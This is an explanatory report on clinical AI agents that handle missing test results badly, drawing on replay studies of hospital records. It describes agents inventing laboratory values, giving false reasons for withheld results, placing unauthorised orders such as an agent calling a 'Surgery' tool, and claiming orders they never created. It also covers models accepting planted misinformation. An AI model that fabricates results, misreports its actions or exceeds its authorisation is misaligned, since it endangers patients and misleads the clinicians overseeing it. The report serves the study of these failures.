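# Fabricated test results and unauthorised test orders by clinical AI agents

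## What a clinical agent does, and what can go wrong when a result is missing

A clinical agent is a language model that works on a patient's case in steps. At each step it chooses what information to request or which order to place, and software carries out the request and returns the outcome. A plain medical chatbot answers from the text it is given, whereas an agent can request more information. The result it wants is often missing, a problem junior doctors also face. Some agents report that the result is missing, while others make up a value, order tests without authorisation, or send the same request repeatedly. Researchers have documented these failures since 2024, mostly by replaying the records of past patients.

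Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies of clinical AI agents. They counted a system as an agent only if its language model drives the planning and can use tools, keep a memory or take actions. About 59% of the systems did no treatment planning or prescribing, so research on agents that place orders is still at an early stage.

### The loop

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent loop, built from 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain. The agent first reads the triage record and the patient's account. It then writes some brief reasoning, followed by one line naming an action, such as a request for an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. That line is a tool call, a structured request that software carries out. The software looks up the result in the patient's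 record and adds it, with a price, to the conversation. The model reads the updated conversation and chooses its next action. The loop ends when the agent submits a diagnosis, or at step 20, when the software requires one.

In one of these cases, a 55-year-old man had a three-week history of chest pain when walking. The agent ordered an ECG ($15), which did not show the most urgent kind of heart attack, and then a blood test ($45). The blood test showed no heart damage, but the level of D-dimer, a by-product of dissolving clots, was four times the upper limit of normal. The agent then ordered a CT angiogram ($281), a scan of the blood vessels, which showed clots throughout the lungs. It reached the right diagnosis in four steps, and the tests cost $341.

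A hospital's electronic health record (EHR) is a database of patients' results, notes, medicines and orders. Programs exchange data with it in a standard format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). A FHIR GET request reads data, such as the latest potassium result, and a POST request writes data, such as an order for a new test. A mistaken write can be more serious than a mistaken read, which usually just wastes a step, because it can send a patient for a scan. In *MedAgentBench*, a test environment described by Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025), the agent has at most eight rounds and must choose in each one to read, write or finish. The longer tasks in *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) took 27 tool calls on average.

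Most experiments use the records of past patients instead of live ones. Their usual source is MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from one Boston hospital, open to researchers who complete training and sign a data agreement. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, drew 10,000 cases from it and gave the agent five tools. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes a version with nine tools for reading the record and three for writing to it. All such experiments can return only the results that the treating doctors obtained, so if the agent orders a test that those doctors never ordered, there is no true result to return. Schwethelm and colleagues' software then returns a message that the laboratory is unable to run that test on this patient.

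Values also go missing for ordinary reasons. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, divide laboratory work into choosing the test, handling the specimen, measuring it, and verifying and reporting the result. A value can go missing at any of these stages. Perhaps nobody ordered the test, the red cells burst in the tube, or the result is still waiting to be signed off. Storage can hide a value too. MIMIC-IV keeps results such as "<0.01" in a comment field rather than the number column. Wu and colleagues could recover a readable result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, in 33.1% of their visits from the number column alone, and in 91.2% when they also read the comments. A simulator that read only the number column would have returned "no result" for more than half of these visits, even though the laboratory had run the test.

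### One missing troponin

A hypothetical 58-year-old man has had pressure across his chest for two hours, and his ECG is inconclusive. The obvious next step is a troponin test. The agent requests one, and the software returns a message that no result is available.

The agent might now write, "I asked for a troponin and there is none, so I cannot rule out a heart attack." *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) calls this an honest report. It supplies no value and is the correct response. The paper distinguishes it from an unfaithful refusal, in which the agent also withholds a value but gives a false reason, such as having no permission to view heart tests. A hedged answer gives a value with a warning, and a fabrication gives a value without a warning.

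The most obvious fabrication for this patient would be "Troponin 0.01, within normal limits." A less obvious one, with no number, would be "No raised troponin on record, so heart damage is unlikely." The first half of that sentence is true, but the second treats the absence of a test as a normal result. Sethi and colleagues also count reading a missing value as zero or "none" as fabrication. The agent may itself have caused the empty reply. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory system in which an agent searched for defects at a bonding station under an identifier it had made up. The search found no rows, and the agent reported that quality at the station was excellent. A clinical agent that looks up troponin under the wrong code could make the same mistake.

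The wording of the reply can also lead the agent to order the troponin again. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reproduces an agent's reasoning on a case of suspected bone marrow cancer. The software had described several tests as not available "in round 1". After several refusals, the agent decided to request the bone marrow biopsy again because "it might be available now that we're in a later round". Its reasoning also included the reasonable concern that each failed request used up a turn without moving the case to the next round.

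A fourth possibility is to order a substitute test, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart. This is often good medicine. The prompt in *MedAction* (2026) takes a similar approach. It lists the tests already known to be unavailable, forbids the agent to re-order them, and tells it to turn to diagnoses that other tests can confirm or exclude. The last instruction is risky for the man of 58, because the lack of a troponin result is no evidence about his heart. In a replayed case, however, a missing result shows that the original doctors saw no need for the test. An agent that learned to use this hint would be learning something false about live patients.

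Finally, the agent may simply stop and diagnose a strained muscle, with no mention of the troponin it wanted a moment earlier.

This report uses "compensatory behaviour" as a working label for everything in this example except the honest report and the unfaithful refusal. It is not a settled technical term, and it implies nothing about motive. Other researchers classify these behaviours differently. *AgentHabit* (2026), which deals with everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that ask and wait, agents that proceed on assumptions, flagged or unflagged, and agents that silently leave out the part of the task that depends on the missing information. *Agent-Diff* (2026), on business software, has separate labels for inventing a value, claiming an action the agent never took and claiming a success that never happened. Neither scheme has a category for the repeated order, which *Beyond the Leaderboard*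 (2026) reports as a separate error type.

Agents also invent results when no request has failed. Wu and colleagues describe a 60-year-old woman on dialysis whose troponin was 39 times the upper limit. The agent attributed this to her kidney failure, which can raise troponin chronically. It noted that a second measurement would show whether the level was rising, but never ordered one. It then wrote that her CK-MB, another marker of heart damage, was normal, although her blood draw had not included CK-MB and the agent had not requested it. She had had a heart attack, but the agent diagnosed non-cardiac chest pain. The invented value does not explain the whole error, since the agent had already partly dismissed the troponin before it mentioned CK-MB. But the agent used the value in its final argument as a reason to exclude a heart attack, and a doctor reading that argument would have had no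 cause to doubt the value.

### Four failures that are easy to confuse

This literature uses the word "hallucination" for several kinds of error. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) applies it both to choosing a tool that does not exist and to making up details in a call to a real one. Different distinctions are useful for understanding how an agent's errors affect patients.

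An agent may call a tool that does not exist, in which case the software returns an error. The failed call wastes a step but does not harm the patient unless the delay matters.

An agent may order something that the protocol, the tool list or the responsible clinician does not permit, even though the function exists and would work. For example, an agent authorised only to request blood tests might prescribe a blood thinner. Such an order can harm the patient directly if the software carries it out, or waste one of the agent's steps if a permitted-action list blocks it.

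An agent may order a permitted test that has no recorded result. In a replay, this wastes a step, and also money if the researchers charge for tests. In a working hospital, the laboratory would usually just run the test, so the main concern is whether the patient needed it. An extra blood test is a small burden, but an extra CT angiogram exposes the patient to radiation and an injection of contrast dye. Some of these orders are reasonable, and Wu and colleagues concede that their software charges for a sensible repeat troponin test but returns no result, only because the original team never ordered one.

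An agent may also state a result that nobody obtained. It needs no permission to do this, and the false result can harm a patient directly. In one *MedAgentBench* task, the agent must check a patient's potassium and, if it is below 3.5, order 10 milliequivalents of replacement for every 0.1 below that threshold. If the record held no potassium result and the agent invented a value of 3.1, it would order 40 milliequivalents. The drug is permitted and the arithmetic is right, so the order would go through, and a patient whose potassium may be normal would receive a dose that can disturb the heart's rhythm.

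*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent has the evidence for an action before taking it, even when the action looks correct. It separates calls that gather information from consequential actions, which change something outside the conversation. An action passes only if the agent had already established every required fact about that particular target, so a correct action based on a lucky guess fails. Of the 656 cases, 98 concern healthcare operations.

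Experiments do not always separate these failures. Wu and colleagues ran ten openly downloadable models on 400 patients each and found requests that the software could not execute in 211 of the 4,000 episodes. Most were attempts to manage the patient by waiting for a repeat measurement, calling a consultant or giving treatment. Others named tests that the simulator did not offer, chiefly coronary angiography and stress testing, and the rest were malformed. The total counts calling a consultant, which is not bad practice, the same as giving treatment without authority, which could be dangerous on a live system.

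An agent can also leave clinicians waiting for a result that will not come, because everyone believes an order was placed when none was. Liu and colleagues found that when the two strongest models in their test failed to carry out an action, it was usually because the agent had written the right order in its note but never created it in the record. Sometimes the agent receives a false confirmation that its order succeeded. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) took orders that agents had written in *MedAgentBench* and sent them to the record server themselves. The server rejected some that the benchmark had confirmed as successful. The benchmark confirms any order in a readable format and forwards none of them to the server.

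### What a percentage is a percentage of

Suppose an agent takes six steps for each of 100 patients and gets 30 of the 600 steps wrong. Its error rate per step is 5%, but the share of patients with at least one error depends on how the errors are distributed. That share is 30% if each error involves a different patient, and 5% if the agent gets all six steps wrong for five patients.

Published rates use different denominators. The 211 episodes with impossible requests that Wu and colleagues report make up 5.3% of all episodes, and an episode with four such requests counts once. For tests with no recorded result, they instead report the share of requests, which ranges from 11.4% to 60.2% across models. The 5.3% and 60.2% figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of episodes across ten models and the second is a share of requests by one model. That model, Hulu-Med-30A3,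 placed 1,969 orders for tests with no recorded result, nearly five per patient, and these accounted for 83.7% of its spending.

The number of times researchers repeat a task also affects the rate they report. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs. At the more random of two settings, one small model placed an order at least once in 43 tasks. In 26 of those (60%, or 52% of all tasks), it ordered on some runs but not others. A second model's orders differed between runs at least once in half of the tasks where it ordered anything, but only 29% of the pairs of runs differed. The share of tasks with at least one difference cannot fall as researchers add runs, so a rate from five runs is not comparable with a rate from three.

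Some experiments, including that of Sethi and colleagues, make every lookup fail on purpose, so their rates describe what happens after a failure, not how often users would encounter failures. Suppose one lookup in twenty fails, and an agent invents a value after one failed lookup in ten. The agent then invents a value in one lookup in 200. In a task of 27 lookups, if failures are independent, the chance of at least one invented value is about one in eight.

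## 2024: the first test on real hospital records

By early 2024, language models were doing well on medical licensing examinations. On MedQA, a set of 12,723 questions from the US examination, GPT-4 answered 90.2% correctly. But these questions supply the history, examination findings and test results, so the candidate never has to choose a test or deal with a missing result, and only picks an answer from a list. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), Hager, Jungmann and colleagues tested whether models could gather the information themselves. They knew of only one earlier attempt to follow a model through the whole diagnostic process, which used 36 hypothetical patients and ready-made lists of answers.

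### The patients, the tools and the models

Their dataset, MIMIC-CDM (for "clinical decision making"), contains 2,400 patients from MIMIC-IV who came to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Each had one of four diseases: appendicitis (957 patients), cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder; 648), pancreatitis (538) or diverticulitis (inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall; 257). Hager and colleagues left out patients who had no laboratory tests or no abdominal scan. They blanked out mentions of the diagnosis and kept only the findings from each radiology report, because the radiologist's conclusion often named the disease. They also kept only the first value of each laboratory test, so an agent could not see whether a value was rising.

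The agent started with the patient's history and had three tools: physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging. At each step it wrote a thought, the name of a tool and a request, such as an abdominal ultrasound. If the record lacked a requested laboratory test, the software returned "NA". If it lacked a requested scan, the software suggested a different kind of imaging. The agent finished with a diagnosis and a treatment. In a separate full-information test, the models received the history, the examination, the relevant laboratory results and all abdominal imaging at once, and only had to name the disease.

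Hager and colleagues ran both tests on Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM. All three are versions of Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta allows anyone to download. The researchers ruled out GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM because users of MIMIC-IV agree not to share its data with third parties. According to *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), a notice from PhysioNet, which distributes the database, this agreement forbids sending records to OpenAI's programming interface or entering them into ChatGPT. The researchers also worried that less careful users had already pasted MIMIC records into ChatGPT, so its training data might include the test cases.

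Two medical versions of Llama 2, Clinical Camel and Meditron, took only the full-information test because they produced nonsensical and repetitive text when they had to request information. Llama 2 itself scored 58.4% on MedQA, slightly above GPT-3.5 but more than 30 points below GPT-4. The experiment therefore does not show how the best models of 2024 would have performed.

### Accuracy, and what the agents failed to ask for

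All three models did worse when they had to gather the information themselves.

| Result (%) | Llama 2 Chat | OASST | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, everything supplied | 58.8 | 67.8 | 65.1 |
| Correct diagnosis, agent requests the data | 45.5 | 54.9 | 53.9 |
| Cases in which the agent requested a physical examination | 98.1 | 87.7 | 63.9 |
| Low laboratory values recognised as low | 26.5 | 70.2 | 45.8 |
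| High laboratory values recognised as high | 50.1 | 77.2 | 24.1 |

The accuracy figures are averages over the four diseases, and accuracy varied widely from one disease to another. When the agents gathered the data, they recognised 75% to 82% of appendicitis cases but no more than 48% of cases of any other disease. Appendicitis was easier partly because most of the radiology reports plainly described a swollen or fluid-filled appendix.

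Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the same patients with all the information supplied. They were right in 89% of cases on average, 16 to 25 percentage points above the models. The doctors did not take the version that required them to request each result, so nobody knows how much accuracy a doctor would lose when the software returns "NA" for some requests.

Missing results can explain only part of the models' decline. In every case, the treating doctors had ordered every category of laboratory test that the guidelines call for, so the results were available on request. OASST requested pancreatic enzymes in 56.5% of pancreatitis cases. Hager and colleagues concluded that the models tend to diagnose before they have considered all the facts. This corresponds to deciding early in the missing-troponin example, except that here the result was already in the record.

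However, more information sometimes made these models less accurate. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 points lower with all the information than with only the history and laboratory results. Reordering the same information changed its accuracy on that disease by up to 18 points. An agent that did not request a scan could therefore score higher, so diagnostic accuracy is a poor measure of how well an agent handles missing data.

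The last two rows of the table come from a simpler test. Hager and colleagues gave each model a laboratory value with its normal range and asked for a one-word answer of low, normal or high. WizardLM was right about high values less than a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing. So an agent can quote a genuine result correctly and still wrongly tell the doctor that it is normal. Comparing the quoted number with the record would not catch this error.

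The models' treatment errors were mostly omissions. When they correctly diagnosed appendicitis in a patient who had the appendix removed, they recommended that operation about 97% of the time. But they recommended antibiotics, which the guidelines also require, in only 6% to 26% of correctly diagnosed appendicitis cases.

### Invented tools

The agents made an error in stating an action once every two to four patients. Typically, an agent wrote "Order labs" instead of naming the laboratory tool in the required field. The software still interpreted the request, returned the result and recorded the error.

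The models also tried to call a tool that did not exist about once every two to five patients. The supplement to *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* gives two examples, "Consult specialist" and "Consider the evidence". Neither is dangerous, so the rate cannot be used to estimate how often these agents would place unauthorised orders.

A worked example in the supplement, with an artificial patient, comes closer to such an order. After receiving CT results that showed an inflamed appendix, WizardLM called a tool named "Surgery", with appendectomy as the input. The software returned an error message that listed the three valid tools and instructed the model to choose one or give a diagnosis. WizardLM then correctly diagnosed appendicitis and listed the operation as its recommended treatment. In a hospital system with a working function for booking operations,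 the call might have booked the surgery.

The same exchange contains smaller errors that fit none of the categories Hager and colleagues counted. WizardLM wrote of "right-sided flank pain", although the history described pain in the lower right abdomen, and it called a blood pressure of 104/69 "slightly elevated". Earlier it had requested an ultrasound, and the software had returned a message that none was available. The model then wrote that ultrasound was "not suitable for this case" and ordered the CT scan. The CT scan was a sensible substitute, but the reason given was false. A doctor reading it would think someone had judged ultrasound to be the wrong test, when in fact the record did not contain one.

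### The count that is missing

Hager and colleagues did not measure how often a model stated a laboratory value it had never received, and their software was partly designed to prevent this. The prompt showed the model a template in which each request was followed by a line beginning "Observation", where the result would appear. Because a language model works by continuing text, it could write its request and then fill in the observation with made-up results. The software stopped the model as soon as it produced the word "Observation", because it "would potentially start hallucinating the result of its request". The software then inserted the real result, or the message that there was none.

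This blocked the most direct way for a model to fabricate a result, but it also made it impossible to count how often the models would have done so. A model could still invent a value in its next thought or its final explanation, as in the case of the woman on dialysis whose CK-MB nobody had measured. Hager and colleagues did not check those passages for invented values. They also did not report how often agents requested tests that were missing from the record, which Wu and colleagues measured two years later.

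The researchers gave two reasons for refusing requests for tests that were not in the record. They argued that the record should contain enough for a diagnosis because it holds everything the hospital gathered during the stay. They also argued that a useful clinical system must cope when a scanner or a test is unavailable. The first argument is weaker for an agent that investigates differently from the original doctors, since it may need a test they skipped. The second seems right, but the published scores don't separate coping with missing tests from choosing tests and interpreting results.

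### Two attempted fixes

The models could read only about 2,400 words at once, and a long case could exceed that. When a conversation neared the limit, the software asked the model to summarise each result and replaced the original text with the summary. Without the summaries, average accuracy fell slightly, by 1.3 points for Llama 2 Chat, 0.8 for OASST and 0.5 for WizardLM. Accuracy on diverticulitis fell more, by 2.7 to 4.7 points.

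The model could also have fabricated results when writing the summaries. It was told "Do not invent information", but Hager and colleagues reported no test of whether it obeyed. If a summary contained a wrong value, the model would have treated that value as the patient's result from then on, because the original was no longer in its input.

The other fix was to remove all normal laboratory results before the model saw them. On the full-information test, this raised average accuracy by 6.0 points for Llama 2 Chat and 3.9 for WizardLM, and lowered it by 0.9 for OASST. Accuracy improved most for cholecystitis. With the filter, the model no longer has to tell normal results from abnormal ones, which it does badly. But the filter also removes information that helps doctors exclude diseases, and makes a normal result look the same as a test that nobody ran. Hager and colleagues did not use the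 filter in their other experiments and regarded it as a stopgap for the models of the time.

### Later results on the same patients

Newer models have largely closed the gap on the full-information test. Schwethelm and colleagues, a team that includes Hager and Jungmann, rebuilt the test in 2026 from a new extraction of the hospital notes. Accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 90.4%. These figures are shares of all patients, so they give more weight than the 2024 averages did to appendicitis, the most common disease and the easiest to diagnose. OASST's 67.8% becomes about 75% when counted the same way, so the improvement is still large. The lowest new score came from Qwen3.5 2B, which has about a thirty-fifth of OASST's parameters.

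The data rules had also become easier to work with. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends running models locally, but it allows cloud services that do not keep the data, train on it or let people review it. Schwethelm and colleagues could therefore test Google's Gemini models through a service that retained no data.

In the agent benchmark, which covers 19 diseases, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9%, close to the 88.7% it scored when given full information. Qwen3.5 2B scored only 51.3%, against 82.0% with full information. The two tests use different patients and diseases, so these differences do not solely reflect the effect of having to gather data. But they suggest that a small model can interpret a complete case fairly well and still be poor at gathering the information itself.

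The small model also made many more malformed requests. Schwethelm and colleagues report that these ranged from 0.56% of all tool calls for Gemma 4 31B to 8.10% for Qwen3.5 2B. Multiplying these rates by each model's average number of calls per patient gives about 3 malformed requests per 100 patients for Gemma, 14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74 for Qwen. The categories do not exactly match those of 2024, but the better models now appear to make fewer such errors than the Llama 2 agents did.

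Requests that were repeated or exceeded the benchmark's limits made up 30.64% of the small model's calls. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the share fell from 10.16% to 0.39% when the researchers raised its reasoning setting from minimal to high. The model also made about half as many calls and obtained fewer of the relevant laboratory results. In pancreatitis, the share of cases with a result from every relevant category fell from 78.7% to 47.1%. The model's overall accuracy still rose from 81.9% to 84.2%. Schwethelm and colleagues, too, gave no count of invented values.

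### Training a model to choose tests

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, used the 2,400 cases to train a model instead of only testing one. Their system, LA-CDM, uses one seven-billion-parameter model in two roles. In the first, the model names the most likely disease and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. In the second, it reads that hypothesis and either requests a test or commits to a diagnosis.

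The researchers used the correct diagnoses to train the model's hypotheses. They trained its confidence by rewarding log(c) when the hypothesis was right and log(1 − c) when it was wrong, where c is the stated confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the model is right with probability p, its expected reward is p log(c) + (1 − p) log(1 − c), which is highest when c equals p. Overconfidence therefore lowers the expected reward. A model that is right 60% of the time, for example, averages −0.67 if it states 0.6 and −0.98 if it states 0.9. After training, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 6.9 to 3.7 percentage points.

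When choosing tests, the model received a fixed reward for a correct final diagnosis and penalties for a wrong one, for breaking the required format and for the price of each test. The prices, such as $71 for a complete blood count and $1,306 for a CT scan, came from the Boston hospital's list. The researchers scaled them so that ordering every test would exactly cancel the reward for a correct diagnosis. An extra test was therefore always worth its price if it turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one.

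Training raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 81.3% and cut the cost of tests from $1,522 to $1,296 per patient. A simpler untrained agent reached 74.9%, so part of the gain in accuracy only made up for a weak starting point. A model trained on complete records reached 92.8%, but its tests cost $3,793 per patient. Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that OASST's 54.9% is not a fair comparison, because their own prompt listed the four possible diseases and the available tests. They also tested on only a tenth of the patients, including roughly 26 with diverticulitis, so one patient could move the score for that disease by about four points.

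When a result was missing, the software reported this and asked for a different action. The prompt forbade the agent to request the same test again under any circumstances and warned of dire consequences for the patient if it broke the rules. Bani-Harouni and colleagues did not report how often the agent complied. In one failed case, the trained agent became confident in the wrong disease too early and requested tests that did not exist.

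The researchers acknowledge that the agent could learn to skip an unnecessary test but not to discover a useful one that the original doctors had overlooked. The reward also did not depend on whether the agent's reasoning was true. If the agent invented a normal white cell count and reached the right diagnosis, it would receive the same reward as if it had reported that the count was missing.

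## 2025: invented laboratory tests in the prompt, and warnings as a remedy

Hager and colleagues gave their agents genuine records and observed what they asked for. In 2025 other researchers gave language models a complete case containing one planted false detail and checked whether the models built on it. These models had no tools, so they were not agents. The researchers also tested a simple remedy, a sentence of warning in the prompt, which the developer of a clinical agent could add just as easily.

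### Tests and signs that do not exist

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested large language models on 300 fictional cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. The inventions included a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invention, for example by explaining what a raised neurostatin level meant.

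This method makes scoring simple because no claim about the result of a nonexistent test can be true. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, relied on the same property for 45 orthodontics questions.

Omar and colleagues ran six models with default settings, with a warning prompt, and with the temperature set to zero. They collected one answer per case, model and condition, 5,400 in total, so the results do not show how much a model's answer to the same case would vary between runs. The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. The researchers say this range covers all their prompting methods, but it cannot include the warning prompt, because GPT-4o's rate with that prompt was 23%.

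The warning was one line reminding the model that the information it had received might be inaccurate, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' hospital group. The warning lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, a fall of a third. This is somewhat less than the "nearly in half" that a senior member of the team gives in the press release.

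Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) followed up with *New Model, Old Risks?*, which tested GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, on cases that each contained one invented detail.

| Answers that built on the invention (%) | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six original models | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53 | 23 |
| Average of the other five (calculated from the rows above) | 69 | 48 |
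| GPT-5, in the follow-up | 65 | 7.67 |

Without the warning, GPT-5 hallucinated more often than GPT-4o, but the warning helped it far more. The warning contains no medical facts, so if GPT-5 used it to pick out the invented details, it could already recognise most of them but did not do so unprompted. The warning might also have made it question everything. All 300 original cases contained an invention, so the hallucination rate could not show whether a warned model also treats genuine tests as doubtful. A hospital would need to know this before adding the warning, because the model might dismiss the result of a rare but real test that a doctor had ordered.

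Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At zero, the model takes the most probable next word each time. If the hallucinations had come from random word choice, this setting should have removed many of them, but it made no significant difference. Going along with the invented test was often the models' most probable answer.

### The user's falsehood and the agent's own

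In these experiments the user introduces the falsehood, whereas in the missing-troponin example the agent does. A model that reads about serum neurostatin should question whether the test exists, while an agent without a troponin result only has to report that the result is missing.

The two failures also need different safeguards. A program that compares every value in an answer with the input would catch the invented troponin value but not the neurostatin, which the user typed in. Checking test names against a list of genuine laboratory tests would catch the neurostatin, but it would miss the invented value because troponin is a real test.

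The warning is similarly limited because it makes the model suspicious of the information it receives, and an agent that invents a troponin value has received accurate information. The fall from 66% to 44% is therefore not evidence that the warning would reduce how often agents invent results. In 2026, researchers tested a one-sentence instruction about the status of a retrieval, which is aimed more directly at that problem.

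Still, both failures may happen because the model accepts a premise without checking it. A question about a patient's raised neurostatin presupposes that neurostatin exists, and a request to interpret a patient's troponin presupposes that somebody measured it. In both cases, the easiest answer to write is one that accepts the premise.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that falls between the two. A 29-year-old man wrote that he had had routine blood tests and felt fine. He gave no results, and did not mention INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) or say that anything was abnormal. Mistral 7B, a small open model, replied that his "elevated INR" might point to a problem with his liver or his medication. The model seems to have treated a message about blood tests as a sign of an abnormal result, and then made one up.

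*Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, a study from Mass General Brigham, gives better evidence that models accept false premises from users even when they have the relevant facts. The GPT models complied with all of the study's illogical requests about drugs, although they had the information needed to identify the mistake. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the relevant facts first, the rate of correct rejections rose to 94%.

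The Mass General Brigham team attributes this to sycophancy, an excessive readiness to agree with the user. Sycophancy explains less well why an agent invents values after a failed lookup, because an empty database reply contains no claim to agree with. None of these experiments measured both failures in the same models. If both failures have the same cause, the models that most often elaborate on planted tests should also invent the most values after failed lookups.

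### How far better reasoning would help

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) compared general-purpose models with models adapted for medicine. They used a medical hallucination benchmark and also asked physicians to mark errors in what models wrote about published case reports. For example, one model wrongly listed an "irregular pulse" among a patient's findings in the emergency department.

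Without either prompting for reasoning or search, recent general models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 resisted hallucination well, while the medical models often did so poorly. The recent models improved moderately but consistently when asked to write out their reasoning before answering. Letting models search for information also helped, though less when a model had trouble reconciling what it found with what it had already learned. Neither technique eliminated hallucinations.

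Marimuthu and colleagues, summarising this work, report that it covered 11 models and seven tasks, and that 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations came from faulty reasoning rather than missing facts. This figure does not show that better reasoning would prevent most fabrication.

This figure is a share of the errors that remained, so it can rise even if the model's reasoning doesn't change. For example, a model might make 50 errors from missing knowledge and 20 from bad reasoning. If a search tool removes 40 of the knowledge errors, bad reasoning accounts for 20 of the remaining 30, or 67%, up from 29%.

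Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content as hallucination, including wrong conclusions drawn from correct facts. Better reasoning should reduce errors of that kind, but it cannot tell an agent a patient's potassium level if nobody has measured it. At best, it can help the agent notice that the value is missing.

Knowledge also matters more in some tasks than one might infer from the 64% to 72% figure. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hallucinations in answers about clinical guidelines fell from 42% to 4% when the software retrieved the guideline text for the model. An automated judge counted the hallucinations. The questions were about the contents of documents, so this was a favourable case for retrieval.

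*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), a stroke study, reports a smaller effect from more structured reasoning. A system of several cooperating models had an average hallucination rate of 20.6%, compared with 33.6% for a single model.

In their own experiment, Marimuthu and colleagues measured the accuracy of five systems' answers separately from the truthfulness of their explanations. The systems had to judge how urgently a patient needed care in each of 78 cases. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, was the most accurate, at 84.6%, but 69.2% of its explanations contained clinical details that were not in the patient's message. DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small reasoning model, was the least accurate, at 50.0%, but added such details least often, in 44.9% of its explanations.

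The automated judge also flagged reasonable inferences, such as how symptoms might develop, so these rates overstate fabrication. Even so, limiting explanations to two or three sentences raised the share of Gemma 2 9B's explanations with no added details from 43.6% to 74.4%, while its accuracy fell by only 3.9 points. Asking a model to reason at greater length could therefore produce more false details, even if it also improves the diagnosis.

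### Warnings on real hospital text

In February 2026 Omar, Sorin, Wieler and colleagues published a much larger test in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives the number of models as nine, but The Lancet's commentary on the work, *Large language models and misinformation*, and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) give it as 20.

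*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary on the website HealthManagement, describes the design. Two physicians took real discharge notes from the MIMIC database and inserted one false recommendation into each. One note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The team also used 140 pieces of misinformation from online forums and a set of simulated cases. The standard prompt asked the model to identify any incorrect or fabricated information, a more explicit warning than the one-line warning used in 2025.

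Even so, the models accepted the false content in nearly a third of the runs with this prompt, and in nearly half of those that used discharge notes. They accepted it much less often in forum posts and simulated cases. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false content on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o again accepted it least often. Models tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones, as Kim and colleagues had also found.

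The researchers think how a claim is written affects whether the models accept it more than whether it is correct. Some of their results support this. The models accepted more of the false claims when the prompt appealed to an authority, and acceptance fell to about one in eight when it appealed to popularity. But the three sets also contained different false claims, and advice about cold milk may be harder to recognise as false than a common internet myth.

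Either explanation is a problem for clinical agents, because nearly everything they read comes from hospital records. If one agent writes an invented value into a note, the next agent will read it there, in the format where models are least likely to flag false information.

In 2026 Sharma, working independently, tested whether longer written safety instructions work on real records, using systems in which several models work on a case together. The main measure was how much false content arose within the system itself, so the experiment comes closer to testing an agent's own inventions than the planted-detail tests do. Three of the four sets of instructions drew on documents from the World Health Organization (WHO), the US standards agency NIST and the Coalition for Health AI, and Sharma wrote the fourth. The test cases were 400 synthetic vignettes and 400 summaries of real intensive-care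 stays, with half of the summaries from MIMIC-IV and half from eICU, another research database.

On the synthetic cases, the WHO-based instructions cut GPT-4o-mini's rate of false content by 48%. On the MIMIC-IV summaries, the same instructions raised it by 32.4%. They also raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.9% and for GPT-OSS-120b by 8.6%, and made no significant difference to Llama 4 Maverick. On eICU, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose by 41.6%.

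Sharma made six comparisons on real records and, because each added another chance of a false alarm, counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0083, a sixth of the usual 0.05. None of the six showed a significant benefit. A separate check did not support one possible explanation for this, that the instructions made the models write more and so make more false statements.

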